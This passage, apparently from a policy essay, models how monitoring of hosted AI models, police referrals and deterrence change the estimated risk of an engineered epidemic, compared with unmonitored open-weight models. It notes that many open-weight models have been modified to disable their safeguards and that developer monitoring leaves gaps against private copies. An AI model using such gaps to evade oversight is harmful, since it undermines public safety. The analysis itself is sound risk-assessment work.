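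Now suppose the novices know about the reports and judge the chance of interception correctly. With ε at −1, their attempts fall by 4 per cent if d is 0.1 and by 20 per cent if d is 0.5. The chance of an epidemic falls further, to 0.85 or 0.75 per cent. Most of the benefit in this example comes from stopping plots, which works equally well against people who don't fear prison.

If half of the novices switch to the unmonitored model and nobody is deterred, the chance of an epidemic is 1.0 per cent.

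The open model would refuse to help some of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and that highly motivated people are the greater concern. But a plotter may not need the skill, because other people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

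Investigators may have evidence besides the chat files on a plotter's computer. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on abusive images, points out that some developers record the contact details of people who download their models. A watermark on an image found on a seized device can also identify the model that made it, helping the police distinguish the image's creator from someone who downloaded it. Like the chat files, this evidence helps mainly after the police have a suspect.

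*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests that developers also look for warning signs by studying misuse of similar hosted models and watching modified versions that people host publicly. It says these methods do not close the gap. They could reveal that a kind of misuse is spreading, but they are unlikely to give the police the name of someone running a private copy.

If a developer underestimates how much a hosted model helps people avoid detection, the company can change its filters, refer more users or withdraw the model. But nobody can recall downloaded weights, as Zhang stresses, so the developer has to allow for that error before releasing them.

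### Should a risk model include deterrence?

The best reason to leave deterrence out of a model is that nobody can measure it well, so adding d and ε would add two more guesses. Righetti already expects the attempt rate to be harder to estimate than his other terms, although he thinks government agencies with private information might do better. Murray and colleagues have a similar problem with cybercrime, because attackers publish very little, mostly about their successes, and victims can report only the attacks they notice.

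These guesses also look unimportant next to the existing uncertainty. Righetti's 90 per cent interval for the AI scenario runs from 0.15 to 12.75 per cent a year, a factor of 85. Leaving out a change of 10 or 50 per cent in attempts therefore matters little if the only question is how large the risk is.

It matters more when someone is choosing between two ways of releasing the same model. The number of novices, their laboratory skill and the damage from an epidemic are the same in both cases, so the uncertainty about them largely cancels. In the comparison above, the risk from novices is 1.4 times as high with the unmonitored model if nobody is deterred, and 1.75 times as high if d is 0.5. Those ratios don't depend on the size of the novices' total risk.

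The objection that the worst attackers ignore punishment is a good reason to set the deterrence parameter d low or at zero for them, but not to leave out interception, which needs no cooperation from the attacker. The objection also may not apply to everyone in the AI scenario. Most of the extra risk there comes from people who could not have built a virus before, and nobody knows whether they would be as indifferent to prison as the people who have attempted massacres so far.

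Leaving deterrence out of a risk estimate is cautious only when AI makes capture more likely, for example through referrals. A historical attempt rate already reflects past deterrence, so leaving deterrence out means assuming that the rate stays the same when the chance of capture changes. If AI makes capture less likely, analysts who omit deterrence to be cautious will underestimate the risk. With d at 0.5 and the perceived chance of capture halved, they would report 1.1 per cent instead of 1.7. Righetti makes a related point about the interaction between ability and willingness. He says it is hard to measure but that ignoring it could cause "a large underestimate of the total risk".

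Including deterrence can also lead to error, because a company that wanted to release a model could assume that its referrals deter half of all plotters, and nobody could prove it wrong. A cautious analyst can avoid both this error and that of leaving deterrence out by treating increases and decreases in the chance of capture differently. When a change makes capture more likely, the analyst sets d at zero and counts only the plots that the police would stop. When a change makes capture less likely, the analyst uses a d well above zero. In the examples here, this gives 0.88 per cent instead of 0.75 for the monitored service, and 1.7 per cent instead of 1.1 where AI halves the perceived chance of capture. The rule suits a decision about whether a release is safe enough, but not one about whether monitoring justifies the loss of privacy, because it deliberately ignores some of the benefit of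 monitoring. For the privacy decision, the analyst should show the result for a range of values of d, including zero.
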